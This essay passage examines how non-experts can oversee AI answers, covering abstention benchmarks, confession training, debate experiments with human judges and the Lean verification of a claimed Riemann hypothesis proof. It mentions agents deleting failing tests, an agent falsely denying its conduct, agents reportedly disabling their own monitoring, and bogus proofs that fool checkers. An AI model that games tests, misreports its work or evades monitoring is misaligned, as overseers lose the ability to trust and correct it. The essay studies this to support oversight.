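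The argument is convincing for cases where the model has some internal signal that its answer is doubtful. It explains less about mistakes that appear many times in the training text, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge models also repeat. The chatbot's sentence about addiction could easily be one of these, since so many papers misuse the 1980 letter in the same way. A model trained on them might be so confident in the claim that a penalty of nine points would not stop it from answering. If so, flags based on confidence should work best for obscure facts and worst for common mistakes, which a reader is also most likely to find confirmed elsewhere.

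Somebody also has to choose the threshold. Ideally the penalty would reflect the likely harm of a wrong answer, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the user. The man with back pain could tell his chatbot to answer only if it is more than 90% sure, but he would need some idea of what a mistake about his dose could do to him to know whether 90% is enough.

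### How often current models decline

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall run by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, penalises errors. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, and there is no penalty for declining to answer. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that when the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13. Scores have since risen. A new version, introduced in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. For that version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

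The models reach these scores in different ways. Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, more than any other model listed. Its net score of 46 means that it got about 22% wrong and declined or partly answered the remaining 10% or so. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it got about 59% right and under 5% wrong, and gave no full answer to about 37%. When Fable 5.1 gives a full answer on this test, it is wrong about 24% of the time, compared with about 7% for Carbon.

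For an overseer who cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, the share of given answers that are wrong matters more than the share of questions answered. Carbon is a better choice than Fable 5.1 when the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one. For a question about opioids, the harm is surely greater than that. But someone who checks every answer anyway might prefer Fable 5.1, because it gives more right answers.

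The published scores do not show whether Carbon's refusals were justified. To find out, testers could make it guess at the questions it had declined. If it got one in ten right, the refusals were mostly justified. If it got six in ten right, many of them were unnecessary and kept a lot of correct information from users.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the percentage of times a model answers wrongly, instead of declining or answering in part, when it fails to answer a question correctly. It is therefore not the share of all answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both released in November 2026. Yet only Claude Fable 5.2 answers more of the questions correctly than Astra does. Similarly, *Behold Mythos!* reports that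 Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, came first for recall and 15th for avoiding hallucination.

Part of this pattern arises because the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Fable 5.1's figures imply a rate of about 69%, or 22 wrong answers out of 32. If it had correctly answered the other ten, which it declined or half answered, its rate would have risen to 100% without any new mistakes. A low rate can mislead too. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4%, but its net score is not among the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

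Developers' own figures may use a different definition again. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and a few hours later gave 2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available model's performance. Readers can compare the 2% with the 59% given elsewhere for a closely related model only if they know which questions each test used and what each counted as a hallucination.

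A new model may also just move along the trade-off between errors and refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory. It therefore gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower, though the difference is within the margin of error. The change suits people who value coverage, but the new model seems no better at distinguishing questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. Anthropic also reports finding a surprising number of cases in which another model, Opus 5, confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 could have flagged those answers without being more accurate, because it was already unsure of them.

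The incentives have begun to change. AA-Omniscience now makes up 15% of the general index that Artificial Analysis (2026) uses to rank models, with 10 percentage points for accuracy and 5 for not hallucinating. This is a small part of what Kalai and colleagues asked for. Still, Carbon's results show that a developer can build a model that often declines to answer even while most well-known tests reward guessing, so the tests cannot fully explain why models guess.

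Chatbots that can search the web should make fewer of these errors than models working from memory. But when a search finds nothing conclusive, a test that gives credit only for right answers still rewards guessing.

### Training models to confess

When an AI agent has worked for hours on a program or a literature review, its overseer also needs to know whether it followed the instructions. In December 2025 OpenAI described work on training models to follow their main answer with a "confession", a separate report on where they fell short. The confession earns a reward for honesty, separate from the reward for the answer.

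The two rewards should be separate. An agent that must make a program pass its tests might do so by deleting the test that fails. If a single grade covered both the work and the report, admitting the deletion would lower the grade, and training would teach the agent to keep quiet about it. With separate rewards, the agent keeps whatever reward it got for the work and gets more for admitting what it did. Kalai and colleagues' penalty is similar in that it keeps an honest admission from being the lower-scoring choice.

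A specific confession, such as "I did not open the second source," can be very useful to a layman because it shows him where to look, even if he knows nothing about the subject. He can't act on a general warning such as "this answer may contain errors." But training requires a judge of whether confessions are honest. If the judge regularly misses a certain kind of shortcut, the model can earn the full reward without mentioning it.

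A more basic limit is that a model cannot confess to a mistake it has not detected. Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks, deliberately cuts corners on eight and confesses to seven of those. If it also makes mistakes on another eight without detecting them, the 93 tasks without a confession include nine faulty ones, or nearly 10%. An overseer who judged the remaining work by the share of misbehaviour the agent confessed to would expect only one.

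A system's reports about itself can also be false. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had falsely denied its own conduct, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### What readers make of a flag

A model's internal confidence can be a good guide to its reliability even when its answers fail to convey that confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) compares the model's confidence in its answers with the confidence of people who read them. It measures how much the two differ in how closely they match the model's accuracy (the calibration gap) and in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones (the discrimination gap).

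Readers tended to overestimate the accuracy of answers that came with the model's ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, readers' confidence matched the answers' accuracy more closely. So the model already contained some of the information readers needed, but this was not apparent from its usual fluent prose. Wikipedia's editors have had the same trouble with fluent AI-written text, although they know they are supposed to check it.

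A developer who wants to avoid blame may be tempted to flag everything, for example by having a chatbot end every answer about medicine with advice to consult a doctor. The advice may be sensible, but it accompanies true and false claims alike, so it cannot help a patient with back pain decide which claims to ask the doctor about. After the twentieth repetition he will probably stop reading it, and he may then miss a warning meant for his case.

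Flagging too few claims also does harm, because readers may take an unflagged claim as confirmed. Suppose a chatbot's answer contains 40 claims, four of them wrong. Without any flags, a careful reader might check 20 claims at random and find two of the errors, on average. Now suppose the chatbot flags six claims, one of which is wrong. These flags are informative, since 17% of the flagged claims are wrong and only 9% of the others. But if the reader checks only those six and trusts the other 34, he misses three errors instead of two. He makes 14 fewer checks and probably feels safer than before. If he instead checked the six flagged claims and a random 14 of the others, he would miss fewer than two errors on average, for the same work as checking 20 at random.

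A different layout would make the mistake less tempting. The chatbot could be required to mark every claim, not just the doubtful ones, to show whether it had opened a source and could quote the passage, was relying on memory, or had searched and found nothing. An unmarked claim would then be an obvious defect, and anyone could send the answer back. The marks would also be easier to check than a statement of confidence. If the software logs every page the chatbot opens, a program can compare the log with the marks and reject any claim that cites a page the chatbot never opened. This would catch false reports about what the chatbot did, but not misreadings of pages it did open.

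## Experiments with judges who lack the knowledge

Citations and flags help only if the overseer makes the right decision. Several teams have tested whether people can do so by giving them questions they could not answer on their own, letting them consult an adviser who might be wrong, and comparing their verdicts with answers the researchers knew.

### Questioning a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues ran two such experiments. In the first, 192 people recruited online answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They guessed first, then questioned a language model and answered again, without looking anything up. They knew the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had picked the questions so that the model was right on exactly three of each person's four.

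Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. In the 192 cases where the model was wrong, people found the correct answer 72 times, or 37.5%, which is below the 50% expected from a coin flip. The overall score implies that they were right about 82% of the time when the model was right.

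They did have some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. After an average conversation, someone who began at even odds would put the odds that the model's answer was correct at about 4.5 to 1 when it was right and 2.2 to 1 when it was wrong. The researchers read the 72 conversations in which people overcame a wrong answer. In 40 of them, people had caught the model contradicting itself or had pieced the answer together from its replies to different questions. In another 20, the model had switched to the correct answer during the conversation. In the other 12, the conversation had little to do with people overcoming the wrong answer.

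Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. They moved less towards the model's view and did better on the questions it got wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. Overall they scored 73%, against 69% for the others, but their improvement was not significantly larger than the others'. Their stated confidence was also a poorer guide to whether they were right, probably because the others mostly trusted a model that was right three times out of four.

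### Twenty minutes of research

A few minutes with a chatbot and no sources is a weak test of how well people can check answers, so the second experiment gave participants much more time and let them research online. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions from the same four fields. For each question, they read a long answer by GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. One question asked for a Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the first item on its list was to look up the word that GPT-4 had taken to mean "cry".

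People with the list scored 73% and people without it 74%. After up to 16 hours of research each, neither group was more accurate than someone who accepted every answer unread. Another ten people, who worked without any AI, also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. If the AI's answers made no difference, the two best scores would both fall in this group only about once in 150 times. However, the researchers had not assigned people to the group at random, so it may have included two people who were unusually good at research.

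The most worrying result was that people in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. The list reduced this gain in confidence only for the right answers. A $15 bonus for each correct answer, which the researchers introduced partway through, did not stop people from becoming more confident in wrong answers.

Even a sensible checker would sometimes become more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer rests on six true claims and a wrong one on five true claims and one false one. Someone who checks two of the six at random will miss the false claim two times in three, and should then become a little more confident, going from 75% to about 82%. In the remaining third of cases he finds the error and should reject the answer, so his average confidence in wrong answers should fall to about 55%. The participants' average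 confidence rose instead. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, in which people count every detail they confirm in favour of the whole answer. The questions GPT-4 got wrong may also have been ones where laypeople easily misread what they find online.

A wrong conclusion can rest mostly on true, well-sourced claims, which is a problem for the demand for traceable sources. Each claim a reader confirms makes the conclusion look better.

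The results may differ with current systems. The first experiment used GPT-3.5, according to its methods section, and the second used a 2023 version of GPT-4. Current models make fewer mistakes and probably contradict themselves less, so cross-examination should expose a smaller share of their mistakes. Second-guessing also does more harm as models improve. If people kept the first experiment's success rates of 82% when the model was right and 37.5% when it was wrong, they would score only about 80% with a model that was right 95% of the time, though they would probably learn to trust it more. However, a current model should write better research questions than GPT-4 did. Experts thought only about 40% of GPT-4's questions were likely to help.

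### Why an earlier experiment went better

Bowman and colleagues had reported more encouraging results in 2022. Their participants, who talked to a model, scored higher than both the model alone and unaided people on a test of factual knowledge and a test of reading comprehension. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data to find out how the participants had done this.

On the factual questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a correct answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If people had succeeded by cross-examining the model, one might expect longer conversations to end in better answers. These results suggest that many people answered by themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model told them.

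Such a strategy can outscore both the person and the model even if nobody detects an error. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 four-choice questions and guesses the rest, scoring about 47. A model answers 60% of the questions correctly, with the same accuracy on those the person knows and those the person doesn't. If the person answers the 30 and copies the model on the other 70, the pair scores 30 + 0.6 × 70, or 72. The gain over the model comes entirely from what the person already knew, so it disappears once a better model answers those 30 questions correctly too.

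The reanalysis is only suggestive, because hard questions may lead to both long conversations and wrong answers. It also doesn't explain the reading test result, since conversation length had no clear relation to accuracy in that test. But it fits the later experiments, where the questions were chosen to be hard for people without special knowledge and the advantage disappeared.

### Convincing explanations

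Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared how well people judge claims with an AI's explanation and with the sources behind it. They recruited 80 people online, and each judged 20 claims, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. Some participants saw only the claim, some also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and some saw a short explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from those passages. A fourth group saw both the explanation and the passages, and a fifth saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false.

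The single explanation looked like the best aid. People who read it were right 74% of the time, about the same as those who read the passages (73%), and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But the average hid a large difference between the 78% of claims that GPT-3.5 had judged correctly and the 22% that it had not:

| What people saw | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was wrong |
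|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help. Many said they found the explanation convincing because it quoted the passages, even when the quotations or reasoning were wrong. Giving people the passages as well did not reliably solve this, although they took the time to read them.

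Showing people explanations for both sides removed most of the harm from wrong explanations, but it also made them doubt more of the right ones. In one case, GPT-3.5 invented a ranking to support the false claim that Joe Torre was third in wins among baseball managers. The opposing explanation correctly ranked him fifth, and readers had to choose between two equally fluent paragraphs. Compared with showing a single explanation, showing both lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was right and raised it by 21 when it was wrong. At those rates, showing both improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time. It can still be worthwhile with a more accurate AI if accepting a false claim does much more harm than rejecting a true one.

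### Two debaters or one adviser

In that experiment neither side could answer the other, as they can in a debate. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using questions about science-fiction stories that the judges were not allowed to read. Pairs of people who had read the story, many of them student debaters from New York University, argued for different answers. They could show the judge short quotations, which software highlighted as matching the story word for word. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

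Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after questioning one adviser. They did better after debates despite seeing less of the story, an average of 3.5% of its text compared with 5.8% with an adviser.

A checked quotation is a very strict form of traceable source, since the judge can be certain that the words are in the story. But the adviser still chooses which words to quote. Suppose the question is whether a captain abandons her ship. On the third page she says she will never leave it, but near the end she leaves. An adviser arguing that she stayed can quote the promise accurately and omit the ending. If the judge asks what happens later, the adviser can reply with another accurate quotation about her loyalty. In a debate, the opponent can rebut this by quoting the ending.

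In 52% of the wrong verdicts after questioning one adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of an adviser who was arguing for the wrong answer. Debates went wrong for other reasons. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after a debate, the debater with the right answer had missed useful evidence, and in a quarter, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could reply.

Debates between copies of GPT-4 brought no such gain. Judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after questioning a single GPT-4 adviser. GPT-4 quoted less useful evidence than people did and was bad at lying. Judges were more accurate when the GPT-4 adviser argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

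Within months, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a clear advantage for debate with AI debaters. The debaters were a newer version of GPT-4, which wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a second model chose the most persuasive. Human judges who had not read the stories they were asked about were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with a single adviser, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. People who could read the stories scored about 89% on a similar set of questions, so the debates made up for most of what the judges had not read. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference.

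The judges' confidence also helped separate right verdicts from wrong ones. When Khan and colleagues kept only the verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and 94% of the verdicts on them were right. Out of 100 verdicts, about four of the 65 confident ones would be wrong, compared with about eight of the other 35. An expert who reviewed only those 35 would see about two-thirds of the errors. Confidence was less useful in the debates between people, where judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

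With AI judges, Khan and colleagues could also vary the debaters' skill and the evidence they could show. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but a more persuasive single adviser made them less accurate. The single-adviser result matters for AI systems trained to quote sources that raters find convincing, since the rater hears from only one side. Removing the checked quotations lowered accuracy because the debater with the wrong answer could more easily lie about the story. The AI judges were most accurate when they saw quotations and no arguments.

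In both teams' experiments, the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, and the results depend on this. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human advisers with the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. Given judges' overall accuracy, they must have been right about 88% of the time when the adviser had the right answer. If the adviser were right 90% of the time and judges behaved the same way, judges would be right about 85% of the time, as often as after a debate. A judge who always believed the adviser would be right 90% of the time. The experiments therefore showed an advantage for debate over an adviser who often tries to deceive. Ordinary chatbots are usually right, although a user cannot be sure that any given answer is an honest attempt.

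### Debates without a text to quote

A story contains everything needed to answer a question about it, but a question in medicine or politics can seldom be answered from a single text. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) came closer to such questions by having AI systems debate disputed factual claims. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate. Every kind of judge tested, human or AI, did better with debate than with a single adviser.

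The newest results are weaker. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of little-known questions about science and technology, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. The judges were ordinary people, about half of whom started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. They had no story to check quotations against.

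After a debate, the share of judges with the right answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group finished about nine points ahead, but this gap is slightly smaller than the ten points by which it started behind. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. If all 92 had tossed coins, a score at least as far from half as 53 would come up about one time in six. A group that starts below 50% will also tend to improve if a debate merely makes some judges doubt their answers and guess again.

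Combining several judges' votes raised accuracy to 62.5%, and weighting the votes by confidence raised it to 65.3%. Letting the judges talk after the debate brought no further improvement. Judges who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, so confidence was again a useful but imperfect guide to accuracy.

Carro and colleagues also used AI models as judges. A debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, possibly by chance. Even without a debate, both models were far more accurate than the human judges were after one, which suggests that on these questions, knowing something about the subject helped much more than hearing a good debate.

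A single AI adviser can also create new false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The model could change people's beliefs substantially in both directions, and arguing for the truth gave no consistent advantage. People rated the model as more informative when it promoted the conspiracy than when it argued against it. A correction after the conversation reversed the effect of the conspiracy-promoting model on people's beliefs.

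### One step per judge

A judge may also fail because an argument is too long to follow. One remedy is to split the argument into steps and have different people check each one. The research organisation Ought (2020) tried this with claims about film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. Someone who had read the review wrote a claim that was clearly true or clearly false, and backed it with smaller claims, each supported by quotations. A second reader added quotations against each step. The judges had not read the review, and each saw one step without the others. They estimated how likely the step was to hold, and at least four people judged every step. A claim passed only if all its steps did.

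The method worked better than guessing, but not reliably. Under a simple rule for combining the judges' estimates, nine of 25 false claims passed and 12 of 24 true ones failed. Another rule passed only one false claim but rejected 14 true ones. The researchers chose that rule after seeing the results, so it might do worse on new claims. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and small changes to the rule had large effects on the result. Nobody knew how often a single check would pass a false claim, so the formal guarantees of Zhang and colleagues do not apply here.

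Requiring every step to pass also works against sound arguments, as it did against flawless conference schedules. If judges accept each sound step 85% of the time, only about half of sound four-step arguments pass. In eight of the nine cases where an unsound argument passed, judges had not noticed that the evidence left part of the claim unsupported. One false claim was that a critic was glad a film's political statement had spread abroad despite a ban in China. The smaller claims established that the film was political and that the critic was pleased it was spreading, but not that he was pleased about the politics. He was in fact pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history.

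The second reader could see this gap but could not point it out, because he was allowed to reply only with quotations and no sentence in the review said that something was missing. Ought recommends letting such readers explain their objections in their own words. But this also lets a dishonest reader invent a gap, and the AI judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment did worse when arguments accompanied the quotations.

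### What an opponent adds to a source check

A source check covers only the evidence the writer chose, whereas an opponent looks for anything that would defeat the conclusion. If a chatbot talking to the man with back pain cited the 1980 letter, an opponent could quote the letter to show that its patients were in hospital, then quote the 2024 review of opioid dependence among people with chronic pain. The man could confirm both quotations in a few minutes, though he might never have thought to look for the review.

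This method still needs expertise, but in the opponent instead of the judge, because the opponent has to know about the missing evidence. That was easy to arrange in the story experiments, where both debaters had the whole text, but in medicine nobody has all the relevant evidence. Two copies of the same model may also share a blind spot, and the opponent's silence will then make a wrong claim look safer than it is.

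An opponent that must always object will also attack true answers. The man would hear a fluent case against a correct warning about his dose, and the results of Si and colleagues suggest that he would reject more true claims. One could let the opponent concede when it finds nothing wrong, but then somebody has to check that it looked for errors.

A good debate may still end with a real study supporting each side. One more quotation from the story usually settles a question about a captain and her ship, but weighing two medical studies takes medical knowledge. A man with back pain can still use the debate to decide what to ask his doctor. If one side can't answer an objection that he can check, he may not need to ask. If both sides still have evidence, the question needs someone with more expertise.

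It is unclear whether debate or similar methods would work better than trusting a good chatbot. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with such methods than by consulting a leading model that argued for its own answer. To test this, researchers could give laypeople medical answers from a current model, with its sources, and show half of them objections from an opponent that could search the same literature. The researchers would need to include enough wrong answers to measure separately how often people accept wrong answers and how often they reject right ones. If the model is wrong only 5% of the time, 1,000 answers would contain about 50 wrong ones.

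## The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

People who judge a debate still have to decide which side to believe. In mathematics, an overseer can instead give the argument to a program that checks every step, if someone has written it in a form the program can read. In November 2026, volunteers did this with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody could explain from start to finish, and certified it as correct within a day.

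The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points in the complex plane. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all those other points lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. Thousands of published results assume he was right.

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude. His four-page note described the mathematics only in fragments. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that there was no paper to review, only 17 million lines of computer code without a single comment. Alpöge and Claude had also drafted a prose version, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he did not publish it. At a minute per page,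 reading it would take about two years of full-time work. Alpöge admitted that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Some people found the timing suspicious because Anthropic had made its stock-market debut the day before, but he denied any connection.

None of this mattered much to the people who checked the code. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

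### What a proof assistant does

Alpöge's code is in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant, meaning a program that checks mathematical proofs. Mathematicians usually write proofs for other mathematicians, who can fill in small gaps, but a Lean proof has to contain every step, down to the rules of logic. A small program called the kernel checks each step against a fixed list of these rules. One rule, for example, allows the conclusion "B" from "A" and "if A, then B". To check a step that uses this rule, the kernel only has to confirm that the two occurrences of A match, which requires no information about what A means or why anyone would want to prove B.

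People rarely write all these steps by hand. They use programs that search for them, or ask an AI to write the code. Lecture notes from MIT call this "untrusted search", because the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow, whoever or whatever suggested it. The overseer therefore doesn't need to trust the author. The kernel also checks every step, so it can't miss a mistake by chance, as human reviewers can when they check a random sample.

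But the kernel also raises many false alarms, because it rejects a correct argument if even one obvious step is missing. Supplying all the steps used to take so long that few mathematicians tried, but AI has changed this. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in 13 million lines. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a five-year grant to do much the same thing.

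### An earlier claim

Lean code by itself proves very little. In April 2025, in a discussion archived as *Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Logan, 2025), an amateur posted what he described as a formalization of the hypothesis in Lean. He said it compiled, meaning Lean could process it without errors, and that it contained no "sorry", the word that tells Lean to accept a step without proof.

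David Loeffler, another member of the forum, replied within four hours. The code stated a theorem without proving it. It was also the wrong theorem, because it stated that certain points on Riemann's line are zeros and did not rule out zeros elsewhere. The code leading up to it skipped the hard parts by declaring them as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Loeffler and others also doubted that the code had ever compiled.

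The author posted several revisions. One contained a theorem named as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but its entire statement was "True", which Lean can prove in one word, so it would compile. A theorem's name doesn't affect what the kernel checks, so an overseer who saw only the name and a successful result could easily have believed that the hypothesis had been proved.

### The right statement

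The communities used four criteria to certify Alpöge's proof: the statement is right, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. They took these from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which Buzzard had published on his blog, Xena, eight days before the announcement.

He illustrates a wrong statement with a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will still compile it, since a false statement can be grammatical.

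This mistake would be fairly harmless, because a sound kernel would reject any purported proof of a false statement. A statement that is too weak, like the one in the amateur's first version, is more dangerous, because someone can prove it and appear to have proved much more. So a proof is good evidence that the statement isn't too strong, but no evidence that it is strong enough.

Alpöge used a statement that was already in Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics. It says that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on nor 1 (where the function has no finite value), then the real part of *s* is 1/2. If the statement had not excluded −2, it would have been false and the proof would have failed. If it had mistakenly excluded every point more than a million units from the origin, the proof might have passed without settling the hypothesis.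 Only someone who read the statement and knew the hypothesis could have caught that mistake. *Did you prove it?*, a Lean community guide for people who think they have a proof, says that Mathlib's maintainers had checked the statement. They did this before Alpöge's proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit him.

Most theorems are harder to state. The AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of a large part of algebra. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code define the terms in the theorem's statement, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the most unusual groups. He considers the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for one kind of mistake, since a wrongly defined group would probably leave a real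 one off the list and make the theorem false. But if a definition let in too many groups, the theorem would be weaker and the proof could still pass.

Sometimes the code does not even state the main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard estimates that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For one paper, on a problem open since 1960, the code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code proved more, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper might well assume it did.

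### Compiling the code

Code that doesn't compile proves nothing, and even a successful build can finish without checking the proof. One of the amateur's revisions had a faulty settings file, so the command that should have checked the proof did nothing. An overseer has to confirm that Lean processed the file containing the main theorem, along with everything the theorem depends on.

Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is the fullest record of how people checked the proof. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found that all 175,187 files compiled without errors. He also found that the 8,322 files from the Mathlib library included with the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies. This ruled out the possibility that someone had changed a definition in the library while leaving the text of the theorem the same.

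Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a tool from Anthropic, whose AI had found the proof. But he published the logs, the files and instructions for repeating the checks, so readers don't have to rely on him. Dozens of people reported that the code compiled for them too, though they needed powerful computers. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, so the company lent him one with 96 processor cores.

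### Proving that statement

Even if Mathlib contains the right statement, the submitted code may prove a different one. Lean lets authors redefine notation, so a line that looks exactly like the Riemann hypothesis can mean something else. The code is 17 million lines long, so nobody can rule this out by reading it.

To check that the submission proves the right theorem, volunteers stated that theorem in a separate "challenge" file, which imports only Mathlib and has "sorry" in place of the proof. A program called comparator checked that the statements in the challenge and the submission match exactly, along with every definition they use, directly or indirectly. This check would reject a theorem that stated only "True", whatever its name. A second program, con-leche, repeated the comparison, and both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis.

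Four other theorems in the code state a generalized version of the hypothesis, and the programs matched those too. But Maier points out that the four theorems cover only one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, while mathematicians often use the name "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" for a broader claim. Readers have to learn this elsewhere, because the programs compare definitions, not the names used in announcements.

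### A valid proof

A proof can also rest on unproved assumptions. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those used in other files. Alpöge's five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which are ordinary assumptions of modern mathematics. The list would have shown any use of "sorry" or an invented axiom.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why the list of axioms matters. The security company produced a very short bogus proof that received Lean's usual tick marks, by exploiting a case where two ways of running the same calculation gave different results. The list exposed the bogus proof because it included an extra axiom that told Lean to trust the result of a compiled program. The flaw affected the version of Lean that Alpöge used, but his theorems do not depend on any such axiom.

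The kernel itself may have a bug. In July 2026 a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, passed both Lean's kernel and an outdated copy of nanoda, a separate kernel. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the two kernels had unrelated bugs, and developers had already fixed the one in nanoda. Lean's developers released a fix for theirs within days.

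Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, drew a harsher conclusion. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the kernel had missed. But two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialized in cybersecurity had since found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. A second checker is therefore useful, but only if its errors differ from the first one's. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its author had copied that part of the design. The problem is the same as with volunteers who confuse the same two gazelles, except that here someone can also search for a proof that gets past every checker at once.

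To reduce this risk, Joachim Breitner supervised Claude in writing con-leche, which is both a kernel and a comparison program. It comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) adds that a fault in the software used to run con-leche could still cause an error, so Breitner also had AI translate it into the programming language Rust, creating a version called con-ron. These checks are somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and Claude both wrote con-leche and found Alpöge's proof. But nanoda and lean4lean, which other people developed, both accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

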